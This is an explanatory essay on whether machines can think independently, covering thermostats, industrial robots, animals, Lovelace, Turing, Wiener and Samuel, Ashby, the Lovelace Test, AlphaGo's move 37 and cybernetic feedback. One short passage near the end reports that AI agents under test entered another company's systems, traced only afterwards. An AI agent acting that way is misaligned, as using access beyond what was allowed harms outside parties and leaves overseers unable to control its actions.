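# Independent thought in machines: whether it can be defined, and what the definitions say of thermostats, animals and industrial robots

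## The question and the machines and animals used to test it

A machine thinks independently when its own states represent the world and guide its behaviour. Philosophers, biologists and engineers have proposed many exact versions of this definition, and they disagree about which machines, if any, qualify. In everyday speech, people say that a machine thinks for itself when it goes beyond its programming. That idea is at least as old as Ada Lovelace's remark in 1843 that a computing engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

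The everyday claim mixes two ideas. One is independence, which concerns who or what determines the behaviour. The Open University's *Machines, minds and computers* recounts an example from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things). Wiener pointed out that the dancing figures on a music box have no contact with the world outside the box and cannot vary their pattern. Whoever set the pins in the drum determined all their movements.

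The other idea is thought, which requires states that are about something and can be wrong about it. A belief that today is sunny is true on a sunny day and false on a wet one, and many philosophers hold that nothing represents unless it can also misrepresent. If a mental state simply meant whatever causes it, it could never be wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a small fox causes Joan to believe that a cat is there. Under this rule, her belief would mean "a cat or a small fox", and she would have made no mistake. An account of thought therefore needs a standard for what a state ought to track, separate from whatever causes it. Teleological theories base that standard on biological function, which is roughly what natural selection, or a similar process, selected a thing to do.

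Either idea can occur without the other. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung imagines a robot that selects its movements at random. It can keep moving without help, but its movements serve no purpose and it need not represent anything. A route planner is nearly the reverse. It holds a map that can be out of date, but the driver picks the destination and starts the planner.

### Why agency comes first

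Most of the relevant literature is about agency, the capacity to act for goals, and usually leaves thought for later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, however, describes a standard view, descended from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, that explains action in terms of intentional action. The usual theory built on this view says that beliefs, desires and intentions cause what an agent does. Agency then already includes thought, so there is no weaker capacity to test for first.

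The standard view fits people best. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed one such account in 2009, defining an agent as a unified thing, distinguishable from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. Bacteria qualify, since the definition doesn't require an agent to picture its goal.

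The weaker notion, agency, is also a practical place to begin because it is easier to check. In Dung's account, a system has goals in a minimal sense if its behaviour repeatedly seeks out certain states or avoids others, and an observer can see that from outside. What it takes to have representations is among the most disputed questions in the philosophy of mind. Agency can therefore serve as a first test, since a system that pursues no goals has no use for thoughts about how to reach them.

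If a bacterium is an agent without representing anything, then showing that a robot is an agent leaves open whether any of its internal states are about the world. Definitions of agency also vary widely. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), which defends a more demanding, deliberative conception, notes that some approaches in artificial intelligence extend agency to thermostats. Barandiaran and colleagues define a "minimal" agency that demands little of a mind, but they require an agent to maintain itself by metabolism, which excludes every existing machine.

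Engineers have found the term "agent" similarly loose. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes that an agent must, at minimum, have lasting, measurable effects on its environment, pursue goals that adapt to that environment, and keep track of its state from one interaction to the next.

### A few words of vocabulary

A program is the stored instructions that, together with the inputs, determine what a machine does next. Inputs are whatever reaches the machine from outside, such as a temperature, a key press or a camera image. A policy is the rule a system uses to pick an action based on what it has observed. It may be one line long ("below 19 °C, heat") or take millions of numbers to write down.

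A set point is the value, such as 20 °C, that a control system works to hold. Many control systems hold it by negative feedback, which means they measure the gap between the actual state and the wanted one and act to reduce it. A textbook chapter, Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, gives the example of a car set to run at 65 mph. If the throttle stays where it was on level road, a 1 per cent slope slows the car by 5 mph. If the controller reads the speedometer and opens the throttle in proportion to the shortfall, the same slope slows the car by about 0.05 mph, given the values in the example. The controller responds only to the lost speed and needs no information about the slope.

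### The thermostat

The 2026 paper *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* calls the thermostat a classic example in discussions of agency. The thermostat is an attractive example because one can follow every step of what it does.

Older thermostats contain two strips of different metals, such as brass and steel, bonded face to face. Brass expands more than steel when heated. With the coefficients in UC Santa Barbara's *Bimetallic strip*, a 10 cm length of brass grows by nearly 4 thousandths of a millimetre when it warms by 2 °C, and the same length of steel by a little over 2. Because the bond stops the metals from sliding past each other, the strip bends, and its free end moves much further than either metal stretches. In a wall thermostat, the strip usually forms a spiral, with one end connected to the dial that sets the temperature.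 When the room is cold, the other end touches a contact, which closes a circuit and starts the furnace. When the room is warm, it pulls away. Electronic models replace the strip with a sensor and a circuit that compares the sensor's reading with the set temperature.

A thermostat is designed to switch the heater on at one temperature and off at a higher one. The University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control* explains that without this gap, small fluctuations near the set point would switch the heater on and off for no benefit. Suppose the set point is 20 °C, and the furnace comes on at 19 °C and goes off at 21 °C. If the room is at 18 °C, the furnace is running, and it stays on as the room warms past 20 °C. At 21 °C the circuit opens and the furnace stops. The room may warm slightly more from the heat left in the metal, then it cools past 20 °C with the furnace still off. At 19 °C the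 circuit closes and the cycle starts again.

At 20 °C, the furnace is on while the room is warming and off while it is cooling. What the thermostat does therefore depends on the position of its switch as well as the present temperature, and that position depends on what happened earlier. The snap switches in kettles and coffee makers work in a similar way. They contain a small metal disc that flips inside out at an upper temperature and flips back only at a lower one. Even a very simple controller can have a state of its own that helps determine what it does next. Definitions differ on whether such a simple state should count for anything.

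A plain thermostat of this kind has no program in the strict sense. Its makers built the rule into the metal, so the phrase "going beyond its programming" doesn't literally apply to it. It is also hard to say when such a thermostat is in error. Pearson's chapter describes a thermostat set to 68 °F (20 °C) in a living room with a roaring fire, while someone working in the study sits in the cold. The thermostat has made a mistake if the bend of its strip stands for the temperature of the house, but not if it stands for the temperature of the strip itself. Joan's fox raises the same difficulty. For the thermostat, a person might answer it by pointing to the installer's purpose.

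### Two robots

A taught-path robot is an industrial arm that replays positions a person has recorded or programmed. *Programming Robots* (2021), from the manufacturing trade association AMT, names the handheld teach pendant as the most common way of doing this. Standing near the arm, the operator uses the pendant to nudge the tool into place and then records the position. In an example from a Yamaha manual, ManualsLib's *Teaching Playback*, each key press moves the robot half a millimetre, and holding the key moves it steadily at 50 mm per second. On the Hyundai robots covered in ManualsOnline's *Programming*, one key press adds a move command at the current position, and the settings on the screen determine the speed, the accuracy and how the arm travels between points. Some arms let the operator guide them through the job by hand.

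The result is a list of positions and ways of moving between them, together with what NPTEL's course text *Robot programming* calls peripheral actions, such as closing a gripper. On replay, the controller calculates the points in between and drives the motors through them. This involves plenty of negative feedback, because sensors measure each joint's position and the motors correct any lag, but the feedback concerns only the arm. If somebody leaves the part 3 cm to the left of the recorded position, a robot with no sensor for the part still goes to that position and closes its gripper on air.

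A learned-policy robot moves according to a policy produced by training rather than written by hand. Suppose the job is to lift parts out of a bin. Engineers decide what the robot observes (say a camera image and the angles of its joints) and what it can do (small joint movements, several times a second). The policy is a neural network, a large arithmetical formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the engineers also choose a reward, perhaps 1 for a lifted part and 0 otherwise. The robot, or a simulation of it, makes many attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. Other policies are trained on recorded human demonstrations.

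As Dung stresses, reinforcement learning optimizes total reward over time, not just the next reward. So the policy can come to include moves that earn no reward themselves. The arm might push a part away from the wall of the bin because this makes the part easier to grip, even though no engineer thought of pushing or wrote it into the code.

In the simplest case, training ends before the robot goes to work, and the weights don't change after that. The same observations then yield the same movement, or the same probabilities of several movements if the policy includes a random draw. In that respect the robot's behavior is as fixed as the taught arm's. But it is still unknown which observations will arrive and, in practice, how the policy will respond to them. If a part lies 3 cm to the left, the camera image changes and a well-trained policy reaches to the left. If the part is of a kind that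 never appeared in training, the network still produces some movement, but nobody has checked whether it is sensible.

It is hard to say offhand whether to attribute the push to the engineers, who chose the reward and started the training but did not choose the push itself. Robot standards avoid the question by using "autonomy" to mean performing a task without human intervention, regardless of who set the task.

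### Animals

Animals are the natural comparison because nobody programmed them. If independence meant only having no programmer, every animal would have it, and so would every bacterium. Yet inheritance fixes much of what animals do, in some species even the order of the steps. A digger wasp stocks its nest without being taught, while a rat learns which lever brings food. Any definition that treats the two alike needs to be justified. René Descartes, who likened animals to clockwork, would have had no difficulty treating them alike.

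Dung holds that a system is more autonomous the more it relies on what it has learned and the less on what it started with. His reason is that extensive built-in equipment leaves the designer in control. That reasoning suits robots well, but a wasp has no designer, so the case against counting its inherited behaviour as autonomous has to rest on something else, such as the behaviour's inflexibility. Dung does appeal to flexibility when he counts cats as highly autonomous, because they behave in non-stereotyped ways and acquire new preferences during their lives.

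Animals also matter for the other half of the notion. Biologists can say that a damaged organ fails to do what it is for, although no one designed it. If such functions can supply the standard that Joan's belief needs, an animal's states could be mistaken without reference to anyone's purposes, unlike those of the thermostat by the fire, whose standard came from the installer.

### What a good definition has to do

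Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague idea with an exact one explication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he asked that the new concept stay similar to the old one while being more exact and more fruitful, with simplicity deciding between candidates that do equally well on the rest. For independent thought, similarity means getting the clear cases right. A definition has to count someone who has missed the last train and is working out another way home as thinking independently, and it has to exclude a table. The thermostat is a less clear case. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* reports that most people would refuse to call it a true agent, but other writers knowingly accept it as one, so a definition should not be accepted or rejected on the thermostat alone.

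A definition should also explain why it sorts systems as it does. "Animals can, machines can't" might draw the line in the right place, but it wouldn't explain why the line belongs there. Dung argues for leaving origins out of the definition, so that we ask the same questions about evolved and manufactured systems and discover any difference between them rather than assume it. He adds that an account tells us little if it puts nearly everything on one side of the line. *A Matter of Time*, a paper from June 2026, applies that point to loose talk of goals. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurrent behaviour. If any state that an observer can pick out as preferred counts as a goal, the concept of agency no longer distinguishes them.

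Finally, there must be a way to test whether a system meets the definition. Impressions are unreliable, since people readily attribute desires and intentions to animated shapes moving on a screen. Simply observing behavior also has limits, because systems that work very differently inside can behave alike. Films of the taught arm and the trained arm at work may be impossible to tell apart when every part is in its usual place, but they no longer match if one part is moved 3 cm to the left.

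## Doing more than the instructions say

By the simplest definition, a machine thinks independently if it does more than its instructions say. Discussions of this definition usually start from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. The engine would have taken its instructions from punched cards. In the last note, which Classics in the History of Psychology reprints, Lovelace wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

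Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, but she did not claim that its results would always be predictable. In the preceding note, she pointed out that the engine could evaluate a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as somebody knew which operations to go through. People could even invent arbitrary laws for a series, set the engine to work on them and get results they would not otherwise have thought of, though she expected this to be little more than "a kind of philosophical amusement". She also knew that the engine's course could depend on its own intermediate results. In her worked example, the calculation of the Bernoulli numbers (a sequence of fractions that turns up in many branches of mathematics), the engine follows one of two courses at one step, depending on whether a result is zero. She still denied that the engine originated anything, presumably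 because people had supplied the whole method.

### Turing's replies

Turing (1950) discussed the objection in the paper that introduced his imitation game. In the game, an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing cited the physicist Douglas Hartree, who wrote in 1949 that Lovelace's words left open whether someone could build electronic equipment that would "think for itself". Turing agreed, and added an argument he thought had probably not occurred to Lovelace or Babbage. With enough storage and speed, the Analytical Engine could have imitated any other machine that works in separate steps. So if any such machine could think for itself, the engine could have done so too, given the right punched cards.

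He then restated the objection as the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and answered that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had been hasty. He would assume that the voltage was the same in two places, forget the assumption, and be astonished by the result. But he also thought the claim rested on a fallacy, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. If that were true, working out consequences would have no merit, because everyone would already know them.

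This reply is correct, but it doesn't answer Lovelace, who had accepted that the engine might produce results nobody had thought of. Turing's other reply comes closer. He proposed writing a program for a simple "child" machine and then teaching it, partly by rewards and punishments, much as in reinforcement learning. He had taught one such machine a few things, but admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He accepted the objection that a machine's rules can't change, since they describe how it will react whatever its history, but explained that learning changes only a set of lesser, temporary rules. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

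The teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. Turing therefore thought it strange to say that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. People would know how to order it to learn, but they wouldn't know what method it ended up with. A learned method is an answer to the complaint that people supplied the whole method, but it leaves open whether the machine has reasons of its own.

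### Surprising people and originating something

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, argues that Turing changed the subject when he moved from whether machines can originate anything to whether they can surprise us, because neither requires the other. A rainbow may surprise her though it isn't original, and a friend may come up with an original theorem without surprising her. People can also astonish an audience by following instructions exactly, if the person who wrote the instructions intended that effect.

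Turing stated his view most clearly in a 1951 BBC broadcast, which Delacroix quotes. He said that if a program made a machine do something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something. This view depends heavily on what counts as "interesting", but Delacroix complains that Turing dwelt instead on the failure to anticipate. An attentive mother may be unable to predict what her toddler will do next, but people don't call the toddler original for that reason.

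Delacroix's own standard is much higher. In her view, originating something means interpreting the expectations people share and challenging them in a way those people can still understand. A pupil who has mastered long division has only what she calls operational autonomy, because creative autonomy requires the ability to question and change the rules. Her standard may be right for originality in art or politics, but it is too demanding for independent thought. Someone working out another way home after missing the last train is thinking independently without challenging anyone's expectations. Her criticism of Turing stands without this standard, because surprise depends on what the observer already knows, and the same act by the same machine can surprise one person but not another.

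### Four meanings of "beyond its instructions"

People who say a machine went beyond its instructions may mean any of four things. The behaviour may be undetermined, meaning the program and inputs together do not fix it. It may be unforeseen, meaning it follows from the program and inputs but the designers did not predict it. It may be unintended, meaning the designers did not want it, whether or not they could have predicted it. Or it may be disobedient, meaning it goes against an instruction somebody gave the machine.

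A very small program can separate them. It starts from a whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. It repeats this until it reaches 1, then prints the number of steps. From 5 the sequence runs 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, so the program prints 5. From 26 it needs 10 steps, and from 28 it needs 18. From 27 it needs 111, far more than you would guess from those results, and the number climbs as high as 9,232 on the way.

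The result for 27 is unforeseen, but a person could check every step with a pencil. Mathematicians know of no general formula that gives the number of steps without going through them. Nobody has proved that the program stops for every starting number, although computers have tested every number up to more than 100 billion billion. The programmer understands these few lines completely and still can't say in advance what they will do, but nobody would call the program an independent thinker for that reason.

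Sometimes behaviour is unforeseen only because of what the observer doesn't know. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict the reply to a new number by studying earlier replies. Someone who saw only the replies had no hope of doing so, but Turing could have worked out the answer from the program.

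Bugs produce unforeseen behaviour too. Suppose the programmer types a minus sign by mistake, so that the program triples odd numbers and subtracts 1. Starting from 5, it now goes to 14, 7, 20, 10 and back to 5, and repeats this loop until someone stops it. The loop is unintended as well as unforeseen, but the program as written and the number 5 determine it completely. If the programmer notices the mistake and releases the program anyway, the loop is foreseen but still unintended.

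The program's behaviour is undetermined only if something interferes with it. Suppose the correct version starts from 5 and has reached 16 when a stray particle flips one binary digit in the memory, changing the 16 to 17. The program carries on from there and prints 13 instead of 5. A programmer could get a similar effect deliberately by wiring in a source of electrical noise and using it to determine, at each odd number, whether the program triples the number before adding 1.

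Even then, the program and inputs fix the result if the noise counts as an input rather than as part of the machine. This distinction doesn't matter for most software, because a formula generates the "random" numbers from a starting value, and the same starting value always gives the same numbers.

A computer can therefore depart from what its program and inputs determine only through a fault or noise, neither of which has anything to do with thought. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine in perfect order types a false statement. Only errors of conclusion require the output to mean something, and thought requires, among other things, a state that can be wrong about the world.

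A machine can disobey only an instruction that is separate from its program. Suppose a user of the faulty version presses a key marked "stop" while the program is looping, but the programmer never wrote a line to check the keyboard. The machine keeps running, which goes against the user's instruction but follows its program exactly. A kettle with a broken switch disobeys in the same way. Disobedience would suggest independence only if, at a minimum, the instruction reached the machine and affected its states, and the machine acted against it because of something else it represented.

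### Wiener against Samuel

In 1960, the journal *Science* carried a dispute over whether machines can go beyond their makers. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He argued that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them dangerous. He allowed that people can perhaps, in principle, understand every element of a machine's behaviour sooner or later, but machines work so quickly that this understanding may come long after the machine has finished the task.

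His main evidence was the draughts (checkers) programs developed at IBM, where Arthur Samuel had written the best-known one. Samuel's program looked several moves ahead and scored each resulting position as a weighted sum of board features, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. Samuel wrote in 1959 that he had supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. As it played, it adjusted the weights and replaced features that contributed little with others from the list. Wiener reported that such machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, though Samuel put the figure at 8 or 10 hours.

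Wiener granted that the machines could consider only a fixed range of factors, and that they were clumsy in the end game because they mostly used the same strategy at every stage. But he wrote that people who had played against them found them original in their tactics and even in the detailed weighting of their strategy.

Samuel replied that September. In the passages quoted in Today in Science History's *Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out nothing that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. Samuel had written a program that could beat him, but he denied that it had gone beyond him in any way that mattered.

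Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about the draughts program than it seems. Wiener was describing unforeseen play, and Samuel had the program find the final weights because he could not have written them down at the start. Samuel was denying that the program had a will or did anything its rules did not determine, and his exception for malfunctions covers cases like the flipped digit. He supplied the features, the procedure for adjusting the weights and the aim of winning, and the procedure and the games produced the final weights. His slogan holds for those weights only if putting in a procedure counts as putting in everything that follows from it, which is close to the assumption that Turing had called a fallacy.

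Samuel also claimed that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Compatibilist philosophers would accept neither view, since they hold that a choice can have sufficient causes and still be free. Still, his remark points to a problem with requiring independent thought to be undetermined. If the laws of physics and a person's history fix what the person does, people would fail that requirement along with machines.

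Much of what worried Wiener was unintended behaviour caused by machines obeying instructions literally, which requires no independence. He wrote that if a program runs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

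The victories at draughts don't support his further conclusion that the machines escaped the completely effective control of their maker. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already suggested that a chess machine might defeat its program's designer, and had added that an annoyed designer could easily weaken its play. Samuel could lose every game to his program and still switch it off or rewrite it. Wiener's stronger point was that a machine can act so fast that a person doesn't yet know something is going wrong, and so has no reason to switch it off.

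Samuel had not changed his mind when he commented on Wiener's work in March of that year. Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later writings as showing an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation. He preferred an earlier paper, in which Wiener had said that the danger was human stupidity embodied in machines and that machines had no independent will. Samuel granted that computers had become far more complex since then, but he thought Wiener's earlier conclusion was still valid.

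### Ashby's chess-player

In 1952 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, asked whether a mechanical chess-player could outplay its designer. He tried to show how a machine could end up with more than its designer put into it. An older form of the question appears in theology, where the argument from design relies on the idea that a thing cannot show more design than its maker gave it.

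A chess machine that only applied its designer's opinions about good moves would have the same limits as its designer. Ashby considered a machine that varies its play at random and keeps the variations that turn out well. The results of its games are information that the designer never had. The machine's eventual skill therefore comes partly from the designer and partly from its surroundings, and it can exceed what the designer could have supplied alone.

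Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, illustrated the idea with a numerical example. He needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of one bit, since it settles a question with two possible answers. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the telephone directory. That is a selection of 15.6 bits, because it takes between 15 and 16 halvings to get from 50,000 down to one. Ashby's small selection has led to a much larger one. A designer can do the same by building a device that tests possible solutions until one passes.

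He added that medieval engineers could have argued just as plausibly that no machine could amplify a man's power, since a lever or pulley gives out no more work than somebody puts in. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps a whole factory running. The extra energy comes from the coal, just as the chess machine's extra selection comes from the results of its games.

Ashby's argument refutes the claim that a machine can do no more than its designer can, but it helps less with the question of independence, because even a very large selection can be entirely mechanical. The secretary finds Green's number by following alphabetical order, without needing to judge plumbers.

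### Whether randomness adds independence

Ashby himself thought that variety was easy to produce. He calculated that if one reads the turns of colliding molecules as a code, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a particular short equation more than 100,000 times a second. A doodling child may write the same equation, along with many false ones. As the child learns mathematics, they stop writing the false ones.

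We can test what randomness contributes to the chess machine by removing it and changing nothing else. If a long, varied list of numbers written in advance replaced the noise source, the machine could still try many ways of playing and keep what wins, and there is no reason to expect it to play worse. Ashby's machine, the homeostat, used a table of random numbers, and according to Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), he credited its novelty to this randomisation and not to any innate tendency to change by itself.

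If the designer removes the selection instead, the machine makes random legal moves forever and loses to any competent player.

An arithmetic example from Turing shows the two contributions separately. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, and the only one is 81. Someone who starts at 51 and counts upwards reaches it on the 31st attempt, while someone who draws numbers at random, with repeats allowed, needs about 150 attempts on average. Turing favoured random search when there are many solutions, since an orderly search may have to cross a long stretch that contains none. Under either method, 81 is the right answer because it passes the test, and the order of the search affects only how soon it is found.

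Some definitions of autonomy include randomness. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, counts a software agent as autonomous in some respect, such as its movements, if it can choose nondeterministically between several ways of operating and can change its choice as it runs. His test program moved around a network of computers and collected the names of users logged in to each one. One component used a rule to pick how the program would travel. Another then made a random draw, which confirmed the pick, switched the program to random travel or ended its run. Sanchis reasoned that the agent would be a simple program if it used only the rule, and that its behaviour would be chaotic if it used only the draw. The draw was also meant to protect the agent from outside command.

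The draw does make the agent harder to command, but it leaves the decision to chance, as in Dung's example of a robot that selects its movements at random. It also causes a problem for the definition. Sanchis calls a component deterministic if the same inputs, including internal states, always produce the same outputs. A component that takes its draws from a formula is deterministic by that standard, so an agent that contains it would not be autonomous. An otherwise identical agent with a true noise source would be. Nobody watching the two agents could tell them apart, and it is hard to believe that only one of them is thinking for itself.

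### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a more careful criterion, the Lovelace Test, in 2001. They thought a machine could do well in the imitation game through trickery, and they wanted a test it could pass only by originating something. The test involves an artificial agent, its human designer and some output, such as a story.

To pass, the agent must produce the output through processes it can repeat, rather than through a chance hardware error such as the flipped digit that turned 16 into 17. The designer, and anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources, must also be unable to use the agent's architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions to explain how it produced the output.

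Asking for an explanation is better than asking for a prediction. The small program's 111 steps from 27 to 1 may surprise its programmer, who can still explain them by going through them, so the program fails. BRUTUS, a story generator that Bringsjord and Ferrucci wrote themselves, also fails because they know how it puts its stories together.

The learned-policy robot that came to push parts away from the bin wall is harder to judge. The engineers can describe the training procedure and recompute all the arithmetic that led from the camera image to the push. If that counts as an explanation, the robot fails, and so does every other computer program whose designers can retrace its steps. If an explanation has to show why those weights favour a push in that situation, the engineers may not have one, in which case the robot passes. If a colleague then studied the network for six months and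 found the answer, the robot would no longer pass, although it hadn't changed. Whether a robot counts as original under this test therefore depends partly on how well its engineers understand it.

Delacroix groups the test with Turing's criterion because both judge originality by what people can work out about the machine. The test also can't classify animals, since a digger wasp or a rat has no designer who could fail to explain its behavior.

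In 2014 Mark Riedl proposed a second version, Lovelace 2.0, which drops the condition about explanation. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story or a picture, and sets constraints on it in ordinary language. In one of Riedl's examples, the evaluator requests a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes if it produces an artefact of the chosen type and the evaluator is satisfied that it meets the constraints. A referee checks that the task is realistic for an average person. Evaluators can make the constraints harder each round and compare machines by how far they get.

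Lovelace 2.0 is easier to run than the original test, and its result doesn't change when the designers learn more about their own machine. It may well measure a kind of creativity. But an agent passes by doing what the evaluator asked for, so the test can't show that a machine has gone beyond its instructions.

### Move 37 and a case from 2026

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move was one that professional players would hardly have considered. David Silver, who led the project, later said that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in ten thousand.

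Neither DeepMind nor the experts foresaw the move. It was hardly unintended, since DeepMind wanted strong moves, and it broke no instruction. AlphaGo's search used random sampling, so the program and the position on the board may not have determined every detail of what it did. The randomness helped it search, but the evaluation of the results made the move a good one, much as the test did for the number 81.

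Delacroix accepts that move 37 made experts reconsider their understanding of the game, and she calls it "generative", but she denies that AlphaGo originated anything. She argues that the move was one of many the rules allow, and that the experts did the originating when they recognised that it called their strategic assumptions into question. Neither reason separates AlphaGo from a person. The rules also allowed Lee's moves, and if he had played move 37 himself, the experts would have needed the same insight to see its importance. Turing made this point in 1950, when he remarked that finding something surprising takes a "creative mental act" whether the surprise comes from a man, a book or a machine.

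Delacroix's better argument is that AlphaGo made no effort to interpret or challenge what players expected. This is a claim about how the program arrived at the move, so the experts' astonishment is not evidence for or against it. Settling the matter would require finding out what AlphaGo's internal states represented and how they led to the move.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's August 2026 report on the incident shows that the company traced the intrusion to its agents only afterwards, so their behaviour was evidently unforeseen as well as unintended. Whether it was also disobedient depends on what OpenAI had told them to do.

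## Feedback as a definition of purpose

Definitions based on instructions compare what a machine does with what its makers wrote or expected. A definition can instead be based on how the machine's behaviour relates to a goal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed that a goal steers behaviour through negative feedback. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

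Machines with feedback were already very old. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces them to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, who devised a way to keep the water in a vessel at a constant level so that his water clock had a steady flow. The new step was to use feedback to define purpose, in the same terms for animals and machines. Teleology, or explanation by purposes, was distrusted because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. A feedback system avoids this problem because it responds to the present difference between its state and its goal.

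### Sorting behaviour

Rosenblueth and his co-authors looked at objects only from the outside, through what affects them and what they do to their surroundings. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Since that definition covers almost everything, they divided behaviour in stages.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour into active and passive according to the source of its energy. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only controls energy that remains in the air around it.

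"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes active behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but it holds that purpose in people is a physiological fact. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses the result, and the muscle movements follow automatically.

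A clock is purposeless in this scheme because its hands don't move towards any final position, even though people make clocks for a purpose. The paper's diagram labels the purposeless class "random", although a clock's motion is regular. A gun has no purpose of its own either, since someone can fire it at nothing in particular, but a torpedo that seeks its target does.

The next division depends on whether signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is under way. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for visual signals about the frog's movements to reach the snake's muscles, so the strike has a goal but no feedback. The torpedo keeps correcting its course, and the paper reserves the word "teleological" for such behaviour. Confusingly, it also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that "feedback"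 has two senses here, since a signal from the frog only sets off the strike, while signals from the target continuously adjust the torpedo's course.

Some feedback behaviour involves prediction. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. A torpedo needs prediction to aim ahead of a ship, but not to steer straight at the ship's noise.

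The paper never mentions thermostats, but Nahas puts them with torpedoes in the teleological class. They belong there only if the furnace and its fuel count as part of the system. The switch on the wall would be passive on its own because, like the soaring bird, it only controls energy from outside itself. Together, the thermostat and furnace are active, purposeful and controlled by feedback, though they predict nothing.

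### The loop with a window open

The control loop compares a measurement with the set point:

error = set point − measured temperature

The system's next action depends on the error. With a set point of 20 °C, the thermostat described earlier switches the heater on when the error reaches +1 and off when it reaches −1. In between, it leaves the heater as it is.

Suppose the heater supplies enough heat to warm a small room by 3 °C every 10 minutes, but the room loses 1 °C in that time with the window shut and 2 °C with it open. With the window shut, the room takes 10 minutes to warm from 19 °C to 21 °C and 20 minutes to cool back to 19 °C. A timer could do the same job by running the heater for the first 10 minutes of every half hour. The table compares two identical rooms, one with a thermostat and one with a timer. Somebody opens both windows after 30 minutes.

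| Minute | Thermostat room | Error | Heater | Timer room | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 °C | +1 | on | 19 °C | on |
| 10 | 21 °C | −1 | off | 21 °C | off |
| 20 | 20 °C | 0 | off | 20 °C | off |
| 30 (window opens) | 19 °C | +1 | on | 19 °C | on |
| 40 | 20 °C | 0 | on | 20 °C | off |
| 50 | 21 °C | −1 | off | 18 °C | off |
| 60 | 19 °C | +1 | on | 16 °C | on |
| 70 | 20 °C | 0 | on | 17 °C | off |
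| 80 | 21 °C | −1 | off | 15 °C | off |
| 90 | 19 °C | +1 | on | 13 °C | on |

Until minute 40, nobody could tell from the heaters or the temperatures which room had the thermostat. Then the timer switches its heater off on schedule, while the thermostat leaves its heater on because the error hasn't reached −1. With the window open, the thermostat's heater runs for 20 minutes in every 30 instead of 10, and the room stays between 19 °C and 21 °C. The other room drops by 3 °C every half hour. (In reality the fall would level off, because a cooler room loses heat more slowly.)

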